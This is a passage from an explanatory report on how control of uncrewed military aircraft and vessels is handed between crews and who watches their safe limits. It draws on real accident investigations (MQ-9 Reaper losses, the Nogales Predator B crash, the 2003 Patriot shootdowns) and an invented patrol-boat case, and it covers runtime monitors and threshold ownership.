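Next, the two operators match their controls. If her throttle is at 40% and his is at zero, the boat may slow sharply in front of a ferry as control passes. Operators are most likely to get this step wrong when they are in a hurry. In November 2015, according to the U.S. Air Force, an MQ-9A crew diagnosed a failed starter-generator, declared an emergency and asked to hand off to the closest alternate launch and recovery crew, as guidance required. *A Failure to Calibrate*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the second crew tried to take control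 without calibrating its equipment for an MQ-9. The aircraft went into reverse thrust, stalled and lost height.

The frigate's operator then says aloud that he has control. Until he does, the flagship's operator is responsible for steering. A spoken acceptance keeps it clear throughout who has control, as the US Department of Defense recommends.

To confirm the transfer, the receiving operator changes the boat's course slightly and watches it turn. He also checks that the boat has stored his instructions for what to do if the link is lost. The flagship keeps its own link open until he has finished, so that it can take back control.

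Finally, both crews record the time, the names, the software version, the limits and the open faults, because spoken briefings lose information. Suppose each briefing has a 95% chance of passing on word of a particular fault. A 20-hour flight with a new pilot every two hours has nine changeovers, so the last pilot has only about a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of hearing about a fault the first pilot found. A written list that every pilot reads avoids this cumulative loss.

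The 95% figure is invented. Accident reports cannot supply the real one because boards investigate crashes and do not count the changeovers that went well. The chain is shorter when two pilots take turns, since each already knows much of what the other would tell him.

### The MQ-9A lost in the Mediterranean

On 16 December 2024, an MQ-9A Reaper took off at 13:00 GMT from an undisclosed place in the US military's European area. The launch crew then handed control to a mission crew at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. The aircraft belonged to the 432nd Wing in Nevada, and the mission crew came from the same wing's 20th Attack Squadron, which is based in another state. According to Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025), the squadron had flown Reapers since 2011, but no Reaper had visited Whiteman until July 2024.

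The second mission pilot took over at about 14:50. He had not expected to fly that day, but the operations supervisor had asked him to give a break to a pilot who faced eight hours at the controls. A new sensor operator, who runs the cameras, took over at about 16:00. At 17:00 the second pilot was briefing his relief, the pilot he had replaced about two hours earlier. Eighteen seconds later, the engine's torque fell to zero within one second.

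The engine's electronic controller then switched to backup mode, which transferred control from software to the pilot. In that mode, the pilot manages the fuel with the throttle, and the software stops limiting torque and exhaust temperature. The pilot had to take this on while the aircraft was losing speed. He went to full power with no effect, then turned back towards the airport. He and the sensor operator worked through several checklists and swapped workstations in case his console was at fault, but it wasn't.

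At 17:16 a detector found metal in the engine oil, and about two minutes later the crew shut the engine down. The crew had control throughout, but an Air Force liaison officer and the operations supervisor, who were not at the controls, made the final decision to give up the aircraft and directed the crew to bring it down in the water. The last data arrived at 17:23. The crash hurt nobody and cost the government about $13.2 million.

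Colonel Rick Schuessler, who led the investigation for the U.S. Air Force, found that a coupling between the engine and the propeller had failed. The data logs strongly support this finding. Two systems reported different engine speeds, both accurate, which can happen only when the propeller has come loose from the engine. A missed briefing or misplaced lever could not have produced those readings. The manufacturer, General Atomics, thought a worn retaining ring was the most likely cause, but Schuessler could not confirm this because nobody recovered the wreckage. He found that human factors had played no part, and he had too little evidence to name any substantially contributing factor.

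The engine failed during a changeover briefing, on an aircraft whose owner was in Nevada and whose pilots were in Missouri. The evidence does not support blaming the crash on that arrangement. The changeover may even have helped a little, because it meant a second pilot was present.

Divided ownership limits what a pilot can know about an aircraft. The ring had a history of excessive wear, so the engine's maker, Honeywell, had begun replacing it every 3,000 hours as well as at the 6,000-hour overhaul. This ring was about halfway to its next replacement. The aircraft had also logged an engine-metal warning in July, but then flew 618 hours without another. A pilot in Missouri could not inspect the ring. His predecessor could not have warned him about it, because the mechanics had followed the rules and had no sign that it was about to fail.

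### The crash near Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B (an earlier name for the MQ-9) lost engine power and crashed near Nogales, Arizona. This time the transfer of control was the immediate cause. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft and used it to watch the border, and General Atomics flew and maintained it under contract. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

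The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. A contractor's pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent usually worked the camera from the second. One lever had a different function on each. On the flying console, the forward position let fuel reach the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and was typically in the middle position because that locked the iris.

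If the second console took control with its lever still in the middle, the engine would stop. The checklist therefore required a pilot in each seat and required the pilot to match the levers before switching. Under the border agency's own procedure, the avionics technician was to act as co-pilot during the switch.

The pilot took over at 03:00. When the first console locked up about half an hour later, he asked the agent to move and switched control to the second console. He did not use the checklist and later said he had been in a hurry. The agent had left the station, and nobody acted as co-pilot. According to the recorded data, the switch happened at 03:32:57, the lever was in the stop position one second later, and an engine warning followed three seconds after that. An alarm sounded, but it used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant a lost satellite link.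 The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why.

The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match, and 27 hours on the Predator B. He had not completed the ground or flight training events on handover. A trainee at the border agency told General Atomics that the pilot could fly if an instructor was in the ground station, before the Air Force's representative had decided whether to approve him. The instructor was in a hangar across the ramp during the emergency, and the pilot called him by cell phone. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force's representative rejected the pilot because of the missing training.

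The station's log already listed 16 lockups since the previous December, with no data on their causes. Two had delayed that evening's launch. The technician had swapped the processor cards between the consoles on the advice of the manufacturer's staff in California, and the trouble seemed to go away. The pilot described his 03:00 briefing as normal and said that nothing had changed with the flight. This crew needed to be ready to change consoles at any moment, but people can easily leave a fault out of a briefing when it hasn't recurred for eight hours.

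The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the instructor's absence. It listed the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the agency's inadequate surveillance of the program as associated factors. Starting with the pilot is fair, because moving one lever would have kept the engine running. But the checklist was the only safeguard against a routine camera setting stopping the engine, and the people who could have changed that worked for the manufacturer and the agency.

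The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) includes 17 recommendations to the border agency. The first was to have General Atomics modify the system so that nobody could shut the engine down by accident. Others called for a backup pilot or an equivalent safeguard, clearer alarms and expert oversight of the contractor's maintenance. The first recommendation would replace a procedure with a design change, and MIL-STD-882E ranks design changes far above procedures. Crews aboard a vessel can also lose track of console settings, as sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain did before its collision in 2017.

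### When the link fails

When the link is lost, control passes from the operator to preset software without anyone offering the system, giving a briefing or accepting control. The system then follows instructions that someone stored earlier, perhaps for a different place or part of the mission.

A handover can go badly even when both crews follow normal practice, as a crash in May 2017 shows. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* covers an MQ-9A that belonged to the 432nd Wing but was under the control of a squadron from another wing when it crashed. At 20:03 GMT, a mission crew handed the aircraft to the landing crew near the airfield. The landing crew's checklist required the pilot to send it a new emergency mission, the route it flies if it loses contact. He went through the steps, and a message on his display briefly showed that the station was transmitting,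 but the aircraft never received the route. He had two more occasions to send it during the descent, and there is no evidence that he did.

About two minutes after taking control, he also switched off the modem that linked the aircraft to the mission crew. Landing crews commonly did this early so the mission crew could move on to other work. At 20:25, another MQ-9A, which was on the ground and transmitting at high power, drowned out the aircraft's signal. The landing crew could no longer see what the aircraft was doing, so they followed the emergency procedure and cut their own signal to it, expecting it to fly their route.

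After the landing crew lost the aircraft's signal, the aircraft flew the mission crew's route. Mission crews commonly left old waypoints in place, and these took the aircraft away from the airfield, back towards the area it had come from. The early waypoints also switched off the radio transmitters that the landing crew needed to find it, which was standard practice for a mission far from the airfield. Another mission crew tried to help, but the modem was off. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the signal was lost.

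So the mission crew had chosen the behaviour, but for a part of the flight that was already over. The board named the radio interference and the failed upload as the causes, and both crews' habits as substantially contributing factors. It found no evidence that anyone had broken a directive. Each habit made sense to the crew that had it. The mission crew's habit saved time, and the other crew's avoided editing a route it rarely needed. The crews belonged to different wings, and neither had a strong reason to ask how its habit would combine with the other's.

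At Nogales, the crew caused the lost link on purpose. The technician switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would climb and fly its preset route, but it could not climb because its engine was off. It sank below the line of sight and, to save its battery, shut down the satellite system that an automatic engine restart depended on.

Several parties had shaped that route, according to the NTSB. A second contractor, Organizational Strategies, had picked the waypoints from a satellite-image website, where some pictures were one to three years old. The border agency checked them on the same website, and neither organization confirmed by any other means that the points avoided populated areas. The pilot who set up the flight entered the first heading and altitude, and one of the pilots moved the first waypoint during the flight. The Federal Aviation Administration's permit set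 out general lost-link procedures and required the pilot to tell air traffic control which route applied. Nobody told the controllers, and they assumed that the aircraft would fly the path it had taken before.

The Predator B could not land on its own. If nobody restored the link, it would follow its route until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the way. Whoever drew the route therefore also decided which people on the ground would be at risk, and those who drew it used a website to do so. The aircraft glided down without power and landed within 100 yards of a house. The NTSB recommended that the agency design its routes to reduce the danger to people below and train pilots to know where the aircraft would go.

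Sometimes an aircraft that loses its link does something nobody chose. In 2016, an MQ-1B drone lost its link, headed for a waypoint that no one had planned, and gradually descended into the ground. The U.S. Air Force concluded that failing flight software had probably corrupted the drone's emergency mission.

A boat that loses contact can stop, although drifting in a busy strait at night is also dangerous. Suppose company D's software sends the patrol boat home after 30 seconds without a link, and squadron A entered its own harbour as "home". That setting was sensible in A's training waters, but on B's patrol the straight line home crosses a ferry route. B's commander should approve a different preset before the first patrol, because the danger is now in his waters.

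## Who checks that the system stays within its safe limits?

The invented patrol boat can detect a lost link by counting 30 seconds without a signal. Its other limits are harder to check because no one is aboard to watch the waves, and company D's update changed the radar that counts nearby vessels. Throughout a patrol, a person or software has to compare the boat's situation with its limits, and someone has to be able to act on the result.

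### How engineers set the limits

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), describes a method for setting limits. Developers first define what the system will do without human help. For the patrol boat, that might be following a route and avoiding collisions, but not coming alongside a pier. They then write down where and in what conditions it will do those things. They work out which situations could arise there, look for the dangerous ones, decide how the system must behave in each, and gather evidence that it does.

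It is hard to know how finely to describe the conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers list "walls" and "doors" but overlook glass ones, which a laser scanner may not detect. The category "vessels" can also be too broad. A wooden fishing boat gives a weaker radar echo than a steel ferry, so engineers can learn little from trials with ferries about how well the system detects fishing boats. But each added condition or level increases the number of combinations to test. Six conditions with five levels each make 15,625 combinations (5⁶), far more than any navy will test at sea. Engineers have to test a sample, simulate some of the rest and judge how far the results generalize.

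A crew can receive the resulting numbers without the reasons behind them. In the patrol boat's trials, say, the radar detected small craft at 2 nautical miles in calm water but at only 0.8 miles in 2.5-metre waves, and the boat needed half a mile to turn away safely, so the engineers set the wave-height limit at 2.5 metres. An officer aboard B's flagship who sees only the number may assume that it is meant to prevent capsizing and decide, because the hull looks sturdy, that 3 metres will be fine.

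A boat inside all its limits can still be in danger. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every situation in a complex, open environment such as a city street, and a busy strait is surely no easier. Some dangerous situations that nobody has studied will fall within the declared limits, and a monitor that checks only those limits will not raise an alarm.

The limits may also change during a voyage. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) expect most autonomous vessels in the near term to switch between remote control and several levels of autonomy, sometimes within one trip. B's commander might allow the boat through a harbour entrance when the operator is steering but not when the software is. Whoever watches the limits therefore needs to know which of them is steering. Barker and colleagues also report that most trials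 of autonomous vessels have been one-off exercises in a limited range of conditions, so trials of one vessel may be weak evidence about the next.

### How the limits go out of date

A boat can exceed its safe limits because the weather gets worse, but the limits themselves can also become wrong while the weather stays the same.

Even weather limits can be hard to check. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature falls, rain turns to sleet and then to snow, with no clear point at which the robot should stop. The boat's wave limit is similarly vague. Sailors usually give wave height as the average of the highest third of the waves, and single waves can be about twice that. A 2.4-metre sea is therefore within the limit if the limit refers to this average, but it can include a 4-metre wave, which breaks the limit if it applies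 to single waves.

Even in perfect weather, a new mission can take the boat beyond the conditions it was tested in, for example if B asks it to follow a smuggler's launch closely at night. An enemy can fake satellite navigation signals so that a boat three miles outside its patrol area reports a position inside it. Wear affects the boat more slowly. Sensors drift as they age, particularly in harsh places such as the sea, and a boat with worn steering gear may need more than half a mile for a turn that once took half a mile.

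The US Department of Defense warns that if a machine keeps learning in service, the changes invalidate its earlier tests. If one of ten identical boats keeps learning, it may come to behave differently from the other nine, and evidence about them would no longer apply to it. The Department suggests a learning mode that people can switch off.

Test evidence can go out of date even when nobody has changed the software, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own tools and sources. In one of its invented scenarios, an agent keeps a picture of shipping up to date from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside the observations, and the officer who takes over cannot tell them apart. The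 agent's behaviour now depends on stored material that did not exist during testing, but its version number is the same, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again. A check on version numbers would have caught company D's update, but it would miss this kind of change.

### Limits in a place with an enemy

Richard and colleagues consider borrowing an approach from automated driving. Car developers declare the range of road types, weather and speeds within which a car may drive itself, then test the car on samples from that range. In military command, the conditions are much harder to state in advance, and an adversary is trying to make the system fail.

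For the patrol boat, the adversary is probably the bigger difficulty, because an adversary can adapt to the boat's limits in a way that rain cannot adapt to a car's. A smuggler who learns that the boat turns back when it counts eleven vessels within five miles can send out eleven fishing boats. Publishing the limits helps everyone who has to respect them, but it also lets an enemy work out which conditions to create. B's commander therefore has a good reason to keep the limits from the fishermen, even though they have a good reason to want them.

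Richard and colleagues respond that testers should vouch for an agent only in a defined role and context, and that software should enforce some constraints while the agent runs. Where nobody can get the evidence, the military should set conditions under which approval expires and name who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Approval for the patrol boat might expire after 90 days, or immediately if someone jams its navigation.

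Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mostly American, British and NATO ones. They inferred the difficulties from those practices and from how agents work, not from operational tests. They also studied agents that help run a headquarters, which is a much broader job than that of a boat that only navigates. Stored inferences are a problem for the boat only if its software keeps them, but an enemy can exploit its safe limits whatever software it runs.

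### Five possible monitors

At least five parties could watch the patrol boat's limits. The times below are rough ones for the invented case.

| Monitor | Information available | Time to react | Stop authority | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at the console | Live position, speed, radar and camera | Seconds if she is alert, longer if she has to work out what is happening | Usually, within B's orders | Her attention drifts, or she misreads what the software is doing |
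| Unit commander (B) | Mission, weather, nearby ships and threats, but faults only if someone reports them | Minutes | Yes | He never hears of the problem, or wants the patrol to continue |
| Remote monitoring group (C) | Engine, radar and navigation data, perhaps late, plus trends over weeks | Minutes to hours | Only if orders grant it | It warns the wrong office, watches too many boats or loses the data link |
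| Engineering office or supplier (the program office or D) | Test results, design assumptions and fault reports from other users | Days to weeks | Rarely over a patrol, though it may withdraw a software version | It learns too late how B is using the boat |
| Runtime monitor | Whatever its sensors measure | About a second, or minutes if it must average readings | Only the responses its designers built in | A sensor is faulty, a threshold is wrong, or no sensor covers the danger |

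The operator is well placed to monitor the limits because she has live data and the controls. But Hawkins and colleagues point out that monitoring is dull and people are generally bad at it. An operator who rarely steps in also loses practice, and when she does have to step in, conditions will usually be difficult. They cite experiments in which drivers who took over from an automated car needed about 35 seconds to steer it steadily. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers about 360 metres in that time. The operator may have more room than a driver, but she is also watching the sea through a camera.

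She can also do harm by stepping in. If the boat turns towards shallow water to avoid a craft that her camera does not show, she may take over and steer it back into the craft's path. Hawkins and colleagues therefore count a mistaken override as a separate danger.

Asking her to approve the software's recommendations does not solve this. Richard and colleagues observe that approval becomes routine as a system grows more reliable, and they want militaries to record how often and why operators reject recommendations. A log with 400 approvals and no rejections could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading its recommendations.

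Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* takes a similar view of operators, who guide, observe and terminate but in some ways have less control than anyone else involved. It says commanders should set up the maintenance and monitoring regimes and oversee updates. That is sensible when one commander has both the boat and its mechanics. When squadron A lends the boat to B, however, the role is split between two people, because A's commander runs the maintenance and B's commander runs the patrols.

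A shore team can be very effective. *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (Panter and Falcone, 2022) describes the Mayflower, an uncrewed civilian research ship that crossed the Atlantic in 2022. A metal coupling on its generator failed on the first attempt, and the ship had electrical trouble on the second. Constant monitoring and contact with a team ashore allowed both faults to be identified before they became catastrophic.

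The Mayflower, however, did not have to hide from an enemy. Panter and Falcone, who have both served as US Navy surface warfare officers, warn that an uncrewed warship that keeps reporting its condition also gives away its position and perhaps that of ships nearby. If B's commander orders the boat to stop transmitting while a hostile aircraft is overhead, centre C stops receiving its data. He may be right to give that order, but he then needs another way to check that the boat is within its limits until it transmits again.

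Company D and the program office act too slowly to protect tonight's patrol, but they may be the only people who know that another navy's boat had the same radar fault last month, or that the ten vessels in the trials were all made of steel.

### Where the gaps appear

Before the collision with the fishing vessel, centre C's analyst had information that B's commander lacked, but the commander, not the analyst, had the authority to act on it. A lack of either information or authority can make a monitoring plan fail, so giving C more screens or B more powers would not have helped. The US Department of Defense calls it "key" that a commander who can take back control has enough awareness and response time to do so, but does not say how much time is enough.

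A less obvious gap appears when two groups each have the information and authority to act, and each relies on the other. Suppose the operator and C would each catch 90% of excursions alone. If they work independently and each stays as diligent, together they catch 99%. But if each relaxes because the other is watching, and each catches only 60%, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²), which is less than either would catch alone. These figures are invented, and real pairs might do better or worse, but they show why a second monitor does not always make a system safer.

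Some warning signs have no sensor. Panter and Falcone explain that sailors on a crewed ship listen for odd noises in a diesel engine and notice water or particles in the oil while the readings are still within limits. When weeds clog a cooling-water intake, they see the pressure change and clean the intake. They can also push a loose circuit card back into place. Engineers can fit an uncrewed boat with microphones and oil sensors, but they have to anticipate each fault to fit a sensor for it.

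When no sensor directly measures a condition that has a safe limit, engineers can use a stand-in. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that may drive itself only in rain below a certain intensity. The car can't measure rain intensity, so its software checks whether the windscreen wipers have switched to rapid, which happens before the rain reaches the limit. The patrol boat's software could similarly estimate how rough the sea is from how much the boat pitches and rolls. But a boat running with the waves may move more gently than one heading into them, so the same sea could register as within the limit in one direction and beyond it in the other.

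Panter and Falcone also point out that the computers that monitor a ship's power and cooling need power and cooling themselves. If a pump stops, the computer that should report it may overheat and shut down before it can do so, and C's screen will show no alarm. C therefore has to treat missing data as a warning, which will produce many false alarms because links also drop for harmless reasons.

### One nautical mile

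The patrol boat is doing 20 knots, or 20 nautical miles an hour, when it crosses one of its limits. The data reaches C 60 seconds later. The analyst sees the problem immediately but needs another 120 seconds to reach the officer with stop authority. In those 180 seconds the boat travels:

20 × 180 ÷ 3,600 = 1 nautical mile, or 1,852 metres.

This estimate is generous because it assumes that the analyst was looking at the right screen, that the officer decided at once, and that the boat stopped as soon as he gave the order. If those steps take another 90 seconds, the boat covers a mile and a half.

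If the operator has live data and permission to stop the boat herself, and needs 12 seconds to act, the boat travels about 120 metres in that time. With a runtime monitor that reacts in one second, it travels about 10 metres. Slowing down also shortens the distance, and at 5 knots the boat travels only a quarter of a mile in the original 180 seconds.

Whether a mile matters depends on the limit. If the limit is the edge of the patrol area, B can draw the warning line a mile inside it, if he knows about the delay. For the faulty radar, a mile is far too much. A boat that detects a wooden craft only half a mile ahead will reach it in 90 seconds. By then, C will have had the data for 30 seconds and will still be trying to get through. C could not prevent that collision, however diligent it was, but it could prevent the next one, because late contacts over several hours form a pattern that C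 is better placed than the operator to spot. C should therefore watch for slow changes, and someone or something closer to the boat should watch for fast ones.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether a system is within set limits and triggers a safe response if it is not. The US Department of Defense points to an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269-17. It surrounds complex software that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler, trusted safety monitor and one or more recovery functions. On the patrol boat, it might work like this:

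1. Company D's navigation software proposes a course and speed.
2. The monitor reads the boat's position, speed, motion and link quality, ideally from sensors that the navigation software does not use.
3. It compares each reading with a stored threshold.
4. If all the readings are within their thresholds, it passes the command to the engine and rudder.
5. If any reading is outside, it blocks the command and starts a recovery function, such as slowing to 5 knots and turning away from the nearest vessel.
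6. It records the event and sends an alarm.
7. It returns control only after the readings have stayed within a stricter limit for a set time.

If the monitor ended recovery as soon as the waves dropped below the limit, a boat in waves close to the limit might switch in and out of recovery every few seconds. The monitor might therefore slow the boat when the waves reach 2.2 metres and release it only after they have stayed below 1.8 metres for 20 minutes.

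The monitor is easier to test than the navigation software because it is simpler. The navigation software may respond differently to similar scenes, and no finite number of tests can cover every scene. A rule that slows the boat whenever measured waves reach 2.2 metres gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it thoroughly. The US Department of Defense gives the example of a fixed stability check that stops a ground vehicle's software from choosing a path on which the vehicle would roll over. The Department suggests checks of this kind when a person cannot approve or supervise an autonomous function that affects safety. They would limit how long the function runs, where it operates and how it moves the vehicle.

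Other software guardrails are much less predictable. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to interpret clues for search-and-rescue drones. They asked a model twice whether a blue bicycle mattered in the search for someone riding a red one, and got one yes and one no. Their guardrails include a list of safety and regulatory concerns about each plan, also written by a language model, and requests for human approval before actions such as flying into prohibited airspace. The list might include a problem that no written rule covers, which is valuable, but it could also be inconsistent, so a fixed threshold is the better choice for the boat's wave limit.

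A runtime monitor can work as designed and still fail to keep a boat safe. If it counts vessels with the radar that the update changed, it may find eight when there are twelve and leave the boat at full speed. A camera might help because it would be unlikely to miss the same vessels for the same reason. The recovery function can also be dangerous, since slowing to 5 knots in a ferry route replaces one hazard with another.

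### Who owns the threshold and answers the alarm

Someone has to set the patrol boat's wave limit at 2.2 metres rather than 2.5. Sensors are noisy, slow and sometimes wrong, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend using tighter limits than the system's real ones. In their example, a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20, uses a single limit of 12. With such a margin, the patrol boat will turn back in waves it could have handled, and B's commander will notice the lost hours.

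Several people could then change the number. Company D wrote it into the software, squadron A can edit the settings, and B's commander can informally ask the detachment's technician to change it. Raising the threshold to 2.5 metres uses up the allowance for sensor error. Raising it to 2.8 accepts more risk than the program office approved, so whoever has the authority to accept that risk should make the decision. One named person should be responsible for the threshold, know why it is 2.2 and approve any change. Otherwise people will tend to raise it over time, because they see the effect of a missed patrol the same night but don't see the reduced safety margin as quickly.

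Software that adjusts its own thresholds needs an owner at least as much. Richard and colleagues warn that a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline, and they recommend pairing it with a fixed reference. If the boat's radar lost 1% of its detection range every week, a monitor that compared each week with the one four weeks earlier would find a drop of about 4%, which may look like noise. After a year, the range would have fallen by about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵²). Richard and colleagues also say that a main open question is how much change in behaviour should make the military retest a system, go back to an earlier version or retire it.

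Someone must also be on duty to receive the alarm, with instructions for what to do and the authority to do it. An automatic alarm sent to squadron A's closed office would have been no more useful than the analyst's email. False alarms are another problem. If the monitor gives one false alarm a day and one real alarm a month, only about 1 alarm in 31 is real, and an analyst who has dismissed fourteen false alarms in two weeks will very probably dismiss the next one. The owner should track the share of alarms that are false and get the sensor repaired before people stop paying attention.

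### What the rules require after fielding

American rules require the program office to track hazards for as long as a system is in service. In its 2021 unmanned-systems guide, the US Department of Defense says that program managers must keep paying for safety work after fielding. It also admits that many unmanned systems began as prototypes and reached the field "without the benefit of an effective safety program". The guide came out before the 2025 drone memorandum let lower-ranking officers buy small drones themselves.

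Tracking hazards over several years is a different job from monitoring one boat during a mission. The Department recommends warning operators when a system is outside its design conditions, but it does not say who must notice this and tell them. The program office could meet the recommendation with an alarm on the console or a call from centre C, or it could assume that the operator will notice the problem herself.

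Armed systems are also subject to Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. According to the Department's summary in the guide, the directive requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, and assigns responsibilities for developing and using autonomous functions. The summary does not name anyone to watch a particular system during a mission either.

In Britain, the nearest thing to a named monitor is the Delivery Duty Holder, for activities that have one. Barker and colleagues describe several other British documents that bear on autonomous vessels:

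- JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's main policy on the safe and responsible use of AI, sets high-level requirements for governance, ethics and safety.
- Defence Standard 00-056 asks for a safety case. Barker and colleagues found that its latest version, as of 2025, did not address AI.
- Guidance from the Defence Maritime Regulator grades vessels from level 0, fully crewed, to level 5, fully autonomous.

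A level of control describes how much of the work the software does, but it does not by itself determine who checks the software's limits during a patrol.

Hawkins and colleagues limit the York guidance to development and exclude safety management in operation. They do ask developers to define each side's responsibilities where a person must monitor the system and step in. But a developer could follow the guidance carefully and hand over a boat with well-chosen limits before any navy had decided who would monitor those limits.

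Who monitors the limits depends on the system. A Reaper's crew flies the aircraft and watches its gauges, but people away from the controls made the final decision to give up the Reaper lost in the Mediterranean. On crewed warships, sailors watch the machinery around the clock. In 2022, Panter and Falcone expected computers and people connected remotely to take over that work on the US Navy's uncrewed vessels. The Mayflower had its team ashore, but Panter and Falcone do not say who on that team could have ordered the ship to stop.

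The American documents described here do not establish whether B's operator, centre C or squadron A must check the wave height for the lent patrol boat at two in the morning. The order lending the boat would have to name the person responsible, and whom to call if that person cannot stop the boat directly.

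## What have accidents and mistaken strikes shown?

The patrol boat's collision with the fishing vessel is invented. It can illustrate how information and authority can end up with different people, but it can't show that this causes harm in practice. Investigations of real accidents and strikes are better evidence, although investigators rarely describe the problem in those terms. The most detailed investigations concern missiles and aircraft, and the public record on uncrewed boats is limited.

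### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army uses Patriot to track aircraft and missiles by radar and shoot them down. Although Patriot is a crewed system, its software can identify a target and, in one mode, fire at it unless a person intervenes, so its crews face much the same problem as someone supervising a drone. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. On 22 March, they shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. On 2 April, they destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

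The Tornado belonged to the Royal Air Force, and the battery that hit it belonged to the US Army. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, sets out who commanded what. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence. The land commander, in Kuwait, had operational command of the Army's air-defence units. Liaison staff worked in both headquarters.

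This division might have worked, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery that had the voice and data links this one lacked, so it did not have the fullest available picture of the airspace around it.

The Tornado's crew did not know that its identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault. The system answers automatically when a friendly ground station or aircraft sends it a coded signal. The inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely reason was a power failure, which the cockpit might not have displayed. Ground staff had checked the system before engine start and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft did not log a fault. Nobody seems to have had the job of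 noticing that an airborne Tornado was not answering.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They sent the encrypted IFF signal and got no answer. They could not try the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it into their equipment. The inquiry thought the crew's lack of links to headquarters might have made the code harder to get. It concluded that the missing code had made the accident more likely, although a Tornado without power might not have answered that code either.

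The Patriot crew could have held fire for about a minute. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they believed the Tornado was a missile about to hit them. The Tornado's crew could have followed a procedure for a failed IFF system only if they had known theirs had failed.

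The inquiry found that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules of engagement, and it traced the accident to people far from the launcher. The criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, although narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been safer. The crew's training had not focused on false alarms. The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. The Tornado flew at the published height and speed, and its descent matched a missile's profile.

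Friendly aircraft also vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties, in the first 30 days of the war. If, as a hypothetical example, the software caught all nine attacks but mistook 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its alarms. For only 1 alarm in 100 to be false, it could mistake only about 1 sortie in 450,000. A crew trained mainly to recognize threats would have little idea of these odds.

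The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination between the people who plan the use of airspace and those who operate in it. The head of RAF Strike Command added that a control authority should challenge every aircraft's IFF system after take-off and get a reply, a duty that nobody had clearly held before. The Tornado should also be modified to warn its crew whenever the system fails for any reason. The Ministry of Defence said work on the recommendations was under way by May 2004.

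The British inquiry did not cover the F/A-18 shootdown. CNAS (2017), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes both shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a 2005 review of Patriot by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board found a series of human and machine failures behind the war's friendly-fire incidents, and judged Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. These findings suggest the two shootdowns had something in common, but do not establish who could have saved Lieutenant White.

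An earlier Patriot failure shows what can happen when the people who know about a limit are not the people using the system. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Ding (2024) explains that the computer lost precision in tracking missiles when it ran for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists knew this and had written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would leave the computer running for so long. Ding blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors, which left the specialists unaware of how the batteries were working in the field and the crews unaware of why it mattered. He argues that because people understood the cause and had a fix, this accident differed from those that some theorists regard as close to inevitable in complex, tightly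 connected systems.

### How the Navy used a similar system

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from ships. Kahn and colleagues used the two systems to study automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They found that both offer much the same range of modes, from identifying each radar contact by hand to firing without any human action.

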